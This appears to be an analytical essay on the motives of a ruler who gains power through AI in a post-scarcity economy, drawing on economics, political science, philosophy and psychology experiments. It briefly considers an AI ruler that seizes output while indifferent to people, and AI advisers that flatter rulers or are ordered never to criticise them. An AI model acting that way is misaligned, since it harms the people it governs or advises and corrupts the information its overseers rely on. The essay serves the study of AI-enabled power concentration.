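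Once machines provide the revenue, this reason disappears. If a new school's pupils can't make anything that machines don't already make more cheaply, the school adds no income for the ruler to take a third of. Olson also observed that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond what they ate to be worth guarding. A post-scarcity ruler would have no reason to enslave people either, but would also gain nothing by feeding them.

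*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) is more optimistic, though its ruler is an AI that doesn't care about people. Suppose the AI could seize ten units of output this year but only two in each later year, because people would stop bothering to produce. If it instead taxed six units every year, it would have collected more by the third year, so a patient AI would choose taxes. Thompson adds that an AI better than people at everything might still leave routine work to them and concentrate on harder problems. But this protects people only if their work is worth more than the land and energy they use, which the AI could give to machines. Thompson acknowledges that an AI might not need anything people make, and suggests they could pay it not to harm them, but it is hard to see what they could pay with.

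Oil-rich countries are the closest test, because their governments can raise money without taxing people's work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, both compare these governments with ones funded by AI. *Position* says most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on health care, subsidies and public jobs for their citizens. Norway has shared its oil wealth even more widely.

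So rulers who don't depend on taxes may still let their people prosper. But Norwegians can vote their government out, and Gulf monarchs have to worry about revolt. In 2011, as uprisings spread across the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on things like housing and jobs. A ruler whom nobody could vote out or overthrow would have neither reason to share, so other people's prosperity would depend on what the ruler wanted.

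### Staying first while others rise

A ruler who cares only about ordinal rank could be extremely generous. If everyone else in the country had 1,000 gold bars each, he would need only 1,001 to be the richest. He could divide the economy almost equally and let everyone get richer as it grew, as long as he stayed one bar ahead.

Subjects may want to be first too, and they can't all be. An AI whose job was to satisfy everyone's desires could give a Rolls-Royce to everybody who wanted to drive one, but it couldn't make everybody superior to the others. In any ranking of five people, the first is above four others, the second above three, and so on down to the last, who is above nobody. These numbers always add up to ten, so the average person is above two others, no matter how the AI orders the five or how many cars it gives them.

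Guaranteeing the ruler first place would harm the subjects very little, because it removes only one place from competition. It would be worse if everyone's rank became fixed. When nobody will pay for human work, someone born without capital can't overtake an heir by working. Families might keep the ranks they held when AI took over, with the descendants of early shareholders permanently on top. People in such a society could all be rich but unable to raise their rank through talent or effort.

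People may be willing to leave such an order in place. *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which people decided whether to move money from a richer stranger to a poorer one. Quartz's *Humans want equality, researchers found* describes a version in which one stranger had four coins and the other had one. Moving one coin would leave them with three and two, while moving two would leave them with two and three, which is just as unequal but reverses their order. Participants accepted the transfer 77% of the time when it kept the order and 45% when it reversed it, although they knew that chance had decided who started with more.

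The study included more than 1,000 adults and children, according to The World's *Help thy neighbor — but only so much* (2017). Adults in India, China and the United States were about twice as likely to reject a transfer if it reversed the order, and nomadic Tibetan herders disliked reversals even more. Children started to object to inequality at four or five, but to reversals only at six or seven, so they may learn the objection to reversals from others. Benjamin Ho, one of the researchers, said people seem to have an instinct to preserve hierarchies. Participants may also have thought it unfair to take two coins from someone when taking one would narrow the gap just as much.

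Participants in that study had no rank to lose. Kim, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Self-interest overrides rank-reversal aversion in resource distribution*, gave 55 people a rank. Each started second of three and decided whether to accept a transfer between the other two. The transfer never changed the participant's own points, but it could change their rank. They rejected about 35% of transfers that would have dropped them to third, and about 17% of those that would have moved them up or left them second. They objected to the other two swapping places only when their own rank stayed the same.

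Both experiments partly support the hopeful argument, because most people let others gain when the ranking stayed the same. But 15 of the 55 people in the second experiment rejected about three quarters of the transfers that would have lowered their own rank, even though accepting would not have cut their points. Another 12 accepted almost everything, including being overtaken. The stakes were tiny and nobody had spent years fighting to reach the top, so rulers may resist more.

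### When the ruler wants a wide gap

A ruler with a gap preference wants other people to be far below, but may also care how they live. We can see how the two desires interact in a simple model, which is our own illustration and not based on data. The ruler controls total resources *T*, keeps a share *s* and leaves the rest to the subjects. The ruler's satisfaction is

*U* = ln(*sT*) + *a* ln((1 − *s*)*T*) + *g* ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)).

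The first term is the value of the ruler's own resources. The second is concern for the subjects, with strength *a*. The third is the gap preference, with strength *g*, and it depends on how many times more the ruler has than all the subjects together. The logarithms, written ln, make every doubling count equally. Rearranging gives

*U* = (1 + *g*) ln *s* + (*a* − *g*) ln(1 − *s*) + (1 + *a*) ln *T*.

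Total resources appear only in the last term, which doesn't contain *s*. A larger economy therefore makes the ruler more satisfied but doesn't change the share the ruler wants to keep. If *a* is greater than *g*, the best share is

*s* = (1 + *g*)/(1 + *a*).

If *g* is at least as large as *a*, the ruler keeps everything. The table shows what the subjects get when *a* is 0.5.

| Strength of gap preference (*g*) | Subjects' share | Their total after 100-fold growth, compared with today's whole economy | Their total after million-fold growth |
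|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33 times | 333,000 times |
| 0.2 | 20% | 20 times | 200,000 times |
| 0.4 | 6.7% | 6.7 times | 67,000 times |
| 0.49 | 0.7% | 0.7 times | 6,700 times |
| 0.5 or more | 0% | nothing | nothing |

A ruler with a *g* of 0.49 is very greedy, but in a large enough economy the subjects would still be thousands of times richer than people are now. A ruler with a *g* of 0.5 is almost equally greedy but leaves them nothing, because the pleasure of helping them exactly cancels the displeasure of a narrower gap, so the ruler has no reason to give up money he or she could use.

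If the ruler has no further use for money, we can remove the first term from the model. The subjects' share then triples, to 60% when *g* is 0.2 and 2% when it is 0.49. But it is still zero when *g* is 0.5 or more, so satisfying a ruler's material wants doesn't help the subjects if the ruler cares about the gap at least as much as about them.

The model assumes that no lead is ever large enough to satisfy the ruler, which may be too pessimistic. A ruler content with 1,000 times as much as all the subjects combined could leave them 1/1,001 of the total, which would be a fortune in a vast economy.

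A ruler's concern for the subjects might also fade as they get richer. A ruler could hate to see people go hungry but not care whether they own one car or two. Such a ruler would raise everyone to a comfortable level, where concern no longer outweighed the desire for a gap, and then hold them there however much the economy grew.

Nobody has measured *a* or *g* in rulers. Some players in the money-burning experiments destroyed strangers' money with nothing to gain by it, so we can't assume that concern for others always outweighs other motives.

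### Obedience doesn't get cheaper

A ruler's desire to control people is a problem for the small-share argument even if the ruler doesn't mind how rich those people are. A ruler who wants a million tonnes of grain takes a smaller share of the harvest as the harvest grows. But a ruler who makes people ask permission to travel takes the same freedom from a rich family as from a poor one, because economic growth doesn't give anyone a second life outside the ruler's control.

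Abundance gives people more time. If a woman no longer had to work 40 hours a week, and the ruler wanted only two of those hours for a ceremony in his honour, she would still gain 38 hours a week. It would be different if he could summon her whenever he liked or forbid her to marry. Even if he used this power for only an hour a year, she would have to plan her whole life around it.

The ruler might be satisfied with commanding only 1,000 of his 50 million subjects, in which case the rest could be rich and free. The thousand are a small share of the population too, but the wealth of the other 49,999,000 wouldn't make them any freer.

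### Are rich subjects without freedom better off?

Suppose a ruler gives every family a mansion and excellent health care, but nobody can vote, criticise him or leave the country without permission. On a welfare view, which judges a change by how well people's lives go, a family that used to be hungry has almost certainly gained. Millions of South Asians have made a similar trade by going to work in the Gulf states for much better pay than at home, even though they can't vote there and employers have often had a great deal of control over them.

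Those workers are poor, however, and most of them plan to go home. A second mansion is worth much less to a family than the first, and it doesn't make being unable to leave the country any easier to bear. Even if only welfare matters, people who already had plenty might be better off with half the wealth and the right to leave. And if Killingsworth is right that income is linked to happiness mostly because it gives people a sense of control over their lives, wealth may add much less to happiness under a controlling ruler than it does today.

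Relational egalitarians object that this way of judging overlooks how people treat and stand towards each other, which they think matters more to equality than how much each person has. Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) discusses an objection to welfare-based theories. If Dickens's Tiny Tim would be cheerful even without his wheelchair, and the money it cost would console the miserable Scrooge, these theories seem to require Tim to give up the wheelchair. Anderson says that when oppressed people manage to be happy, "this hardly justifies continuing the oppression".

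She also imagines a government that compensates people for being untalented or ugly and sends each of them a letter explaining why. The recipients get real money, but any self-respecting person would feel insulted by the letter. A ruler who gave everyone a mansion to remind them who was in charge would insult them in much the same way.

*Durable Social Hierarchies*, Anderson's essay for the Social Science Research Council, adds a hierarchy of standing to those of power and esteem. People have low standing when their interests count for little in other people's decisions. The three hierarchies usually go together, but under the old English law of coverture, a woman who married a rich man could enjoy far more esteem than a labourer and still be powerless against her husband. Such a wife is probably the closest historical parallel to a rich subject of a post-scarcity ruler.

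In *The Pecking Order*, the philosopher Niko Kolodny (2024) argues that people have an objection to being set beneath another person that unfair shares or violated rights can't explain. In a review of the book, the philosopher James Wilson (2024) explains that Kolodny thinks people have claims to have their situation improved, claims against invasion (such as an attack on their bodies), and claims against inferiority. An ideal state could satisfy everyone's claims to improvement and use force only where justified, but some people in it would still be above others.

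Kolodny (2022), in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, calls what is left over "a stubborn residue". He thinks it explains why people object to corruption, discrimination and undemocratic government even when nobody ends up poorer.

On this view, some inequalities of power are acceptable. Kolodny thinks an inequality matters less if it is brief, easy to escape or limited to certain matters, or if the two people are equals in some other relationship. A bus driver has power over the passengers, but they can get off, and the driver can't tell them whom to marry. A post-scarcity ruler's subjects could not leave. An inequality is also less objectionable if those in charge have no more discretion than their job requires and if everyone has an equal chance to influence them, but a ruler who answers to nobody meets neither condition.

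Someone who holds the welfare view could reply that we object to dictators because they have nearly always made people suffer. When we imagine a kind dictator with rich subjects, we may still be reacting to the real ones. This could explain part of our discomfort, but I doubt it explains all of it. Many people would resent having to bow to a neighbour even if they were certain he would never hurt them. Wilson raises a more specific difficulty, which Kolodny acknowledges. If a ruler gave everyone's interests equal consideration, that alone might make his power unobjectionable, even without democracy.

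In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), Kolodny separates the freedom of having no master from the freedom of having what one needs to live a fulfilling life. A solitary hermit has no master but lacks much of what makes a life fulfilling, such as love and friendship. The ruler's rich subjects may have most of what they need for a fulfilling life while still having a master. Kolodny can therefore agree that they have gained a great deal and still say that the ruler wrongs them. The two views disagree about whether a large enough gain would make up for that wrong.

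Even someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to want more than gifts from a ruler. Wilson suggests that relating to others as equals matters partly because it assures people that nobody will try to subordinate them later. A mansion the ruler can take back tomorrow is worth less than one its owner can defend in an independent court. A ruler who only wants to be the richest person in the country could give subjects that legal protection and stay just as far ahead of them, but one who wants obedience would have to give some of it up.

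## Would members of a ruling group fight over first place?

A takeover with AI might leave several people in charge, such as a president, a general and the head of an AI company. Each could own more than they could ever use, but only one could hold the top position.

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes named three main causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence and glory. He used "competition" to mean fighting for gain and "diffidence" to mean fighting out of fear. People who want glory fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion", or any other sign that someone thinks too little of them.

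Abundance should remove most fighting for gain, since nobody needs to steal cattle when machines can supply beef. Some would remain, because rivals could still want the same coastline, or mastery over other people, which Hobbes also counted as a gain. Fear might get worse, because machines that can mass-produce houses can also mass-produce weapons. Hobbes wrote in *De Cive* (1642) that glory consists in comparison, so if everyone has it, nobody does. The desire for glory is therefore positional, and more goods won't satisfy it.

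Hobbes also saw that one person's love of glory can frighten everyone else into fighting. Some people enjoy conquest enough to continue long after they are safe. Their neighbours may be content with what they have, but must build up their own power or risk losing everything. In a ruling group of five, one member determined to come first could start an arms race among all five.

### Who overthrows dictators?

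Members of ruling groups have often turned on each other. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders, such as ministers and army officers, removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed only 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy.

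In Svolik's account, a dictator and his allies may agree to share power, but no court can enforce the agreement. The dictator gains if he can quietly take more than his share, for instance by putting a cousin in charge of the secret police. His allies can deter him only by threatening a coup, but they may hesitate because they can't see everything he does and could be killed if the coup fails. If they hesitate too often, he becomes too strong for them to threaten. In July 1979, days after Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq, guards led dozens of his colleagues out of a party meeting one by one, and firing squads later shot 22 people.

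Svolik thinks regular party and council meetings help power-sharing last, because allies who can see what the dictator is doing are less likely to mistake an innocent appointment for a power grab. AI might help in the same way if members of a ruling group could inspect each other's machines. But a secret order to obedient machines could take effect in seconds, leaving the other members no time to organise a response.

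We can't tell from Svolik's figures how much the plotters cared about rank. He recorded how leaders fell, and a successful coup brings money, safety and first place together. Idi Amin seems to have seized power in Uganda in 1971 largely because he expected the president to arrest him.

Fear can also set people against each other when none of them lacks anything material. When Mehmed III became Ottoman sultan in 1595, he had 19 of his brothers strangled. They had grown up in a palace, but any of them could have become the figurehead of a revolt. Such killings became rarer after the throne began to pass to the eldest male of the dynasty in the seventeenth century, although the sultans kept the other princes confined to the palace.

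A case from Qatar looks more like a fight over first place. In June 1995 the crown prince, Hamad bin Khalifa, took power from his father, who was in Switzerland. Hamad was already very rich and ran much of the government, so he had little need of money. But he also disagreed with his father about how to run the country, and may have worried about losing the succession.

John Londregan and Keith Poole, in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), found that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries they studied as in the richest. This is some reason to expect that abundance would reduce fighting within a ruling group, but most of the richest countries were democracies, where ambitious people can compete for first place in elections.

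### Do countries fight for standing?

Countries also have no court above them to enforce agreements, and researchers have studied their rivalries in more detail. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014), a review of this research, reports wide agreement that leaders and the public are often "concerned, even obsessed" with their country's status.

Scholars disagree about why leaders fight over insults. A country that never backs down may scare off attackers, so a leader might fight purely to be safer later. Leaders may also fight because they enjoy high standing. Dafoe and colleagues think these motives are so entangled that arguing about which one drives leaders is largely futile. But the distinction matters here, because rulers who no longer feared each other would have only the second motive.

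Researchers have often measured a country's status by counting the diplomats that other countries send it. Newer methods give more weight to diplomats from important countries, so a British envoy in 1817 counted for more than a Swedish one. Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, used a network measure of this general kind to find countries with less status than they would expect. These countries were more likely to start wars and smaller military disputes, especially when they fell short among their peers. Fighting also seemed to work, because countries that started or won conflicts had higher status five and ten years later.

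Losing status may also matter. The political scientist Seulah Choi analysed almost 200 years of military disputes and found that countries were more likely to start one when their diplomatic ties to several different groups of countries were weakening. A ruler who was losing first place might therefore be more dangerous than one who had always been third.

These findings have several weaknesses. A country can have many foreign diplomats because it is a useful trading partner, and it can lose them because other countries have stopped trusting it. That distrust could also lead to war. Robert Trager raises another problem in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Renshon's book on the subject. A country counts as dissatisfied when it has a lot of power but little status, so some of the apparent effect of dissatisfaction may just be an effect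 of power.

Leaders' own words don't settle the matter either. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned that if Russia abandoned Serbia, it would have to "take second place among the Powers". Renshon thinks Russia's leaders cared mostly about status in that crisis. Jack Levy, who introduces the reviews, thinks they feared losing influence in the Balkans and a shift in the balance of power. Levy also points out that Germany had been building a navy to rival Britain's partly for status, but gave up the race in 1911–12 when it became too expensive.

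An experiment avoids some of these problems. For *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), Renshon recruited political and military leaders from a Harvard executive course, along with similar people from the Boston area. He prompted some of them to worry about losing status, then had everyone decide repeatedly whether to keep putting real money into a failing venture. The worried participants put in more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants with little power wasted considerably more money when they feared losing status, but those with a lot of power showed no significant change.

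This is mildly reassuring about powerful people, but the contrast appeared only when Renshon separated the groups, and the experiment did not involve rivals with military power.

Less reassuringly, countries at the top have often kept fighting. *The Past and Future of War* describes great powers that were not content even when others recognised them as the leading power, such as Spain under Philip II and France under Louis XIV and Napoleon. It attributes this to their leaders' hubris, but these rulers also had enemies to fear and territory to gain.

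### What a contest for first place costs

Rivals can waste a great deal even if none of them fires a shot. The economist Gordon Tullock showed this with a simple model in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). Suppose *n* equal rivals spend resources to win a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. If the others spend *Y* between them, a rival who spends *x* can expect to gain

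*V* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

Each rival keeps spending until one more unit of spending raises the expected prize by only one unit. When they all reason this way, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², so together they spend

*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

The table shows the results for a prize worth 100.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Each can expect to gain | Expected gain if they drew lots instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
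| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

Five rivals for a prize worth 100 spend 16 each, which uses up 80% of its value. None of them can do better by cutting back alone, because a rival who spent 10 while the others still spent 16 would expect a net gain of about 3.5, down from 4.

Abundance ends a contest over gold by making the gold almost worthless, but it could raise the value of first place. That value, *V*, is whatever a rival would give up to have it, and people who have everything hardly miss what they give up. Someone who would once have given half his barley to outrank his neighbours might give half a galaxy just as readily if he owned one.

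The competition would matter a great deal if the rivals built weapons and used them. If they only built enormous monuments, the waste might not matter much, because after million-fold growth, an economy that lost 80% of its output would still be 200,000 times as large as today's.

### When the loser already has everything

Unlike the rivals in Tullock's model, real rivals can negotiate, and they usually have good reason to. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two sides that can either agree on how to divide $100 or go to war over it. War costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. It is therefore worth $30 on average to each side, so both would be better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

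First place can't be split in this way. Suppose Ada and Boris each value it at $100. If Ada gets it, Boris gets nothing, so he would rather fight for his $30.

Fearon accepts that indivisible prizes, such as a throne, could cause wars in principle. He doubts that they often do, because the winner can compensate the loser with money or a concession on something else. Princes used to buy and sell land, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

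Fearon does not discuss abundance, but his answer depends on the winner having something the loser wants. Ada must offer Boris something worth at least $30 to him. A medieval prince might have given up his claim to a throne for a rich province. Boris's machines already make far more than any province could, so more goods are worth nothing to him. Abundance could therefore make disputes over first place harder to settle, even as it removed the reason for most others.

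Ada could still offer Boris things that machines can't make, such as the best stretch of coast or the final word on matters he cares about. That may be enough if Boris, like most people, has several interests. But people who have fought their way into a ruling group may be more single-minded about rank than most.

Tossing a coin for first place would give each of them an expected $50, which is much better than war. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts peacefully. But a family that loses one contract can hope to win the next, while Boris, if he loses a toss for permanent supremacy, will not get another. He could still expect $30 from a war, so he has a reason to break the agreement as soon as he loses.

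Some rulers might not want a peaceful settlement. Fearon assumes that nobody enjoys fighting for its own sake, but a ruler who wants to prove that he can beat his rivals can't do so by signing a treaty with them. If Renshon is right that countries have gained status by starting conflicts, fighting may bring status that bargaining can't.

### Could rivals share the top?

Rivals could divide the world so that each comes first somewhere. The Romans tried this in 40 BC, when Octavian took the western provinces, Mark Antony took the east and Lepidus was left with Africa. Within ten years Octavian had pushed Lepidus aside and defeated Antony. Rulers with machines would need each other's land much less than these men did, and if they could settle different star systems, they might have little contact. But separate territories won't satisfy rulers who compare themselves with each other, as billionaires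 seem to, instead of with their subjects.

They could also take turns. Since 1957, the hereditary rulers of nine Malaysian states have taken turns as king, normally for five years each. But the king has little power, because an elected government runs the country. A ruler who controlled all the machines during their turn might refuse to step down. Taking turns can also conflict with people's ideas of how a ruler should behave. The 1870 dispute over the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War, yet Fearon doubts that anyone suggested the two candidates alternate.

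Rulers who cared mainly about esteem could divide the honours, so that one had the finest city and another the best orchestra. Dafoe and colleagues say that countries may do something similar by "opting out" of rankings in which they do badly and creating new ones. This works well for people who want to be the best at something, but less well for someone who wants everyone to agree that he is above the other rulers.

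AI might make these arrangements safer. The rulers could build machines that enforce a treaty and refuse any order to break it, even from the rulers themselves. Boris could then accept a turn in second place without worrying that Ada would cancel his turn in first, and Ada could agree to a coin toss without worrying that Boris would attack if he lost.

Setting this up could be difficult because the rulers would have to agree on the machines' design, check that nobody had hidden a way to control them, and give up their own weapons at about the same time. They might also have to hurry. Fearon explains that a country losing ground to a rival may attack while it still can, because the rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. If Ada's AI were improving faster than Boris's, Boris might have only months to decide. The treaty would also put every ruler under machines that none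 of them could command. A ruler who wanted nobody above him might object to that, though anyone who wanted to be safe should welcome it.

What rulers would lose in a war may do more than any treaty to keep the peace. If war cost Boris more than $50 instead of $20, he would rather come second and get nothing than fight. People with every comfort and perhaps very long lives have a great deal to lose, and the second most powerful person in the world would still have a wonderful life. But rulers could lose little if they sat safely in bunkers while robots did the fighting. Fearon deliberately leaves out wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, and a war between post-scarcity rulers could easily be like that.

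### What the rivalry would do to everyone else

Even a rivalry without a war could be bad for ordinary people. Some critics of concentrated AI power argue that competing rulers will do best if they spend the least on their subjects, since whatever they spend on people can't go into factories or weapons. The most callous ruler might win once rulers no longer need taxpayers or soldiers.

How far giving wealth away sets a ruler back against rivals depends on how much the ruler gives and how long they compete. Suppose two rulers start with equal economies that would double every year, but one of them gives 1% of the total to ordinary people each year. The generous ruler's economy is still 90% as large as the other's after ten years, and falls to half as large only after about 69 years. A ruler who gave away 20% a year would have only about a tenth as much as the rival after ten years. Large gifts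 would therefore put a ruler far behind, but the small gifts that could make everyone rich would rarely decide a short contest.

People who are less worried reply that the contest would be short. They argue that rulers can't pile up weapons forever without using them, so before long one would win or they would all reach an agreement. A ruler who cared about ordinary people could also put everything into winning and be generous afterwards.

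It may be too optimistic to expect the contest for first place to end soon and the winner to be generous to everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union built up weapons for more than forty years without fighting each other directly, and agreements to limit some of those weapons did not end the rivalry. Ordinary people would need food during a contest that long, and the winner might have lost interest in them by the end. A war might end the contest quickly, but it could kill many of them.

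Rivalry could also help ordinary people, because they might be able to leave one ruler for another. Domar's account shows that Russian peasants did better when landowners had to compete for them. Rulers who wanted the most admired country, or the largest number of willing followers, might similarly compete by offering people more freedom. This would work only if people could cross borders, and it would stop if one ruler defeated all the others.

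## Would secure power calm these desires or feed them?

A ruler who had defeated every rival and commanded obedient machines would have less to fear than any past ruler. Some people who study the risks of AI think this security would make most rulers kinder, while others think it would make them worse. Few on either side want such a ruler to exist.

Octavian, Rome's first emperor, fits the hopeful view that secure power calms these desires. In 43 BC he and his two allies published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. After he defeated Antony and had no serious rival, he ruled for about four decades with much less bloodshed. Security may have made him kinder, but he may also have had few enemies left to kill, and the philosopher Seneca later described his mercy as worn-out cruelty.

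### Why a safe ruler might improve

Optimists blame most past cruelty on fear, scarcity and bad information. Kings often killed people who might be plotting against them, because a king who lost his throne often lost his life too. King Leopold's agents in the Congo brutalized people to get rubber, and Russian nobles exploited their serfs for income. They think a ruler with secure power in a post-scarcity world would have no need to fear plots or force people to work.

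Bad information has also done great harm. In 1959 the Communist Party chief of Ryazan, near Moscow, promised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat deliveries within a year. He met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which crippled later production, and he killed himself in 1960. His subordinates had good reason not to complain, but an AI adviser with no career to protect could have told Khrushchev that the herds were disappearing.

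Optimists also think that most people wish others more good than harm, and that this ruler could be kind while giving up almost nothing. He would have decades or centuries to hear his critics, ask his adviser whether they were right, and change his mind. One optimist puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance of a truly horrible ruler, such as a sadist, at 1–10%, but stresses that these numbers are very uncertain.

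Even if the numbers are right, they don't measure how likely the ruler is to give up control. Optimists call people good if they have more goodwill than ill will, and treat a love of dominance as a separate trait. They point out that powerful people usually care for their pets, but pet owners also decide where the animals live and whether they breed. A ruler could be just as fond of his subjects and still make them ask permission to marry.

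### Why he might get worse

Pessimists reply that people usually suffer more as their rulers become more powerful and less accountable. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed millions under British rule, but India has had no famine on that scale since independence. This suggests that people are better off when they can vote their government out. However, Britain was fighting a war in 1943, so an optimist could also blame scarcity and bad decisions.

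Pessimists also doubt that a ruler would keep an honest adviser. They point out that the US government has demanded that the AI company Anthropic not restrict how officials use its models. That is weak evidence that rulers want flattery, since a general can insist that an AI obey orders and still want accurate reports about the enemy. But a ruler may care less about accuracy when the report is about himself. Pessimists expect a ruler who surrounds himself with flatterers to lose touch with ordinary life, become more self-important, and start to see other people as less real.

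Optimists answer that a very capable AI would not flatter anyone by accident, so the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember asking. They admit he might ask anyway, because people often avoid those who raise painful subjects.

Having centuries to improve won't help a ruler who closes off the possibility early. Suppose that on any given day there is a chance *p* that he asks his AI to help him become wiser, and a chance *q* that he makes this impossible, perhaps by ordering it never to criticise him again. The chance that he becomes wiser first is

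*p*/(*p* + *q*).

If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *q* is 2 in 1,000, he has only a one-in-three chance of becoming wiser, however long he lives. The optimists are therefore right only if rulers are much more likely to seek criticism than to silence it for good.

### Safe people still worry about their standing

Many people in rich countries are physically safe but still worry about what others think of them. Critics of the optimistic view expect a dictator to worry about this too, and to shape culture and people's opinions so that everyone admires him.

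Optimists agree that the desire for standing would survive and that cruelty can impress some crowds. But they think worrying about one's reputation is much less stressful than worrying that a successor will torture one's family. They also think the easiest way for a ruler to win people's good opinion is to give them what they want.

A ruler could instead have his AI make everybody admire him, which at least one optimist thinks need not do much harm. I think this underestimates the risk, because he would then hear less of the criticism that optimists expect to improve him.

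### Leaders who can't lose their position

Some experiments support the optimists' claim that insecurity makes leaders behave badly. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments on when leaders put their own power ahead of their group's success. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes the methods in detail.

Participants filled in a questionnaire that measured their desire for dominance, with statements such as "I would enjoy having authority over people", and separately measured their desire for prestige. The researchers then made some of them leaders, who directed a group task, evaluated the other members and decided their rewards. Some leaders knew they would keep the position throughout, while others knew they might lose it depending on how everyone performed. In a third set of groups, everyone had equal authority.

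In one experiment, the group had to build a puzzle, and the leader was told that one member was especially good at it. Leaders with a strong desire for dominance tended to make that member the timekeeper, a job that kept them away from the puzzle, but only when the leaders could lose their position. In another, too many people turned up and one had to leave. The same sort of leader tended to send away the skilled member and keep an inept one. In a third, these leaders withheld useful clues from their own group. Leaders with a strong desire for prestige did none of this, and neither did dominance-seeking leaders when their position was secure or their group was competing with another.

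In *On keeping your enemies close*, a follow-up by the same two psychologists, insecure leaders who wanted dominance chose to stay near a skilled subordinate. When these leaders arranged the seats, they placed them about 5 inches apart, compared with about 25 inches in groups without a leader. Maner and Case conclude that unstable power may corrupt people more than absolute power does.

The secure leaders' behaviour is somewhat reassuring. A skilled subordinate could still have outshone them at the puzzle, yet even those who wanted dominance let that person help. But secure leaders had little reason to sabotage their groups, which is what the researchers measured. They did not measure whether these leaders enjoyed giving orders or would have given pointless ones. The follow-ups also come from the same research group, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

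An experiment with real money supports the view that power feeds these desires. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), cited by Maner and Case, let leaders choose how to pay themselves and their followers. Some options gave the leader more but left the group as a whole with less. In the first study, with 478 people, leaders took these selfish options more often when they had more followers and more options to choose from. In a second study, leaders who had scored well on an honesty test behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time.

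Nobody could overrule or replace these leaders, so insecurity can't easily explain their behaviour. But selfishness earned them money, which would matter much less to a ruler who already had everything money could buy.

### Power without respect

In *The destructive nature of power without status*, Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) tested whether people who have power but no respect treat others worse. They told 213 undergraduates that each would work with a fellow student they would not meet. Some became "Idea Producers", a role they were told others admired. The rest became "Workers", who checked for typos and were supposedly looked down on.

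Every participant chose what their partner had to do to qualify for a $50 prize draw. Five of the ten options were harmless, such as telling a joke, and five were demeaning, such as barking like a dog or saying "I am filthy" five times. Participants with little power knew that an annoyed partner could remove them from the draw, a risk that those with more power did not face.

Powerful students in the less respected Worker role picked an average of 1.12 of the five demeaning tasks, compared with 0.67 for powerful students in the Idea Producer role. Among students whose partners could retaliate, respect made no significant difference to the number picked.

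This result can support either view. The powerful students with respected roles were no more demeaning than the students with little power, so power alone did not seem to corrupt them. But the powerful Workers were also safe from retaliation, and that safety did not make them kind and may just have let them act on their resentment.

Fast and colleagues suggest that the same combination may explain why guards mistreated prisoners in the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971. That experiment is poor evidence, because archival research has since shown that its organisers encouraged the guards to be tough. Their own result is also shaky. If respect made no difference to powerful people, a gap at least as large as theirs would appear by chance about 3% of the time, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Research on Research Institute's *Did you know this study was replicated?* reports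 that a project completed in 2026 repeated the work of 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and only about half held up.

If the result is real, an honest adviser could sometimes be dangerous. A ruler surrounded by flatterers may believe that people respect him, but an honest AI might tell him that most of his subjects despise him. He might then humiliate the people beneath him, as some of the powerful Workers did, rather than ask what he had done wrong, as optimists hope. Fast and colleagues suggest that flattery or respect might prevent this, in which case a vain ruler could be easier to live under if nobody told him the truth.

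### Does power reduce empathy?

In a 2006 experiment, the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to remember having power over someone and others to remember someone having power over them. Each person then drew a capital E on their forehead. Those who had remembered having power were about three times as likely as the others to draw it so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing other people's points of view.

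The finding has not held up well. According to FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, the large replication project Many Labs 3 found no evidence that power affects perspective-taking. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead study in person and adapted it for online participants in Britain and the United States. Only the American online group leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 means no effect, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.33.

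One explanation for such failures, offered by Lammers and colleagues, is that recalling a time when one had power may change behaviour only if the memory comes easily. That is possible, but it also suggests that the method is a poor guide to how power affects people who actually have it, since they don't have to search their memories for it.

Pessimists can't rely much on other famous findings about people at the top either. A 2012 paper reported that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other road users, and journalists often cite it as evidence that the rich are selfish. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* reports that two large replications of the 2012 field studies found no sign that people of higher social class behaved worse.

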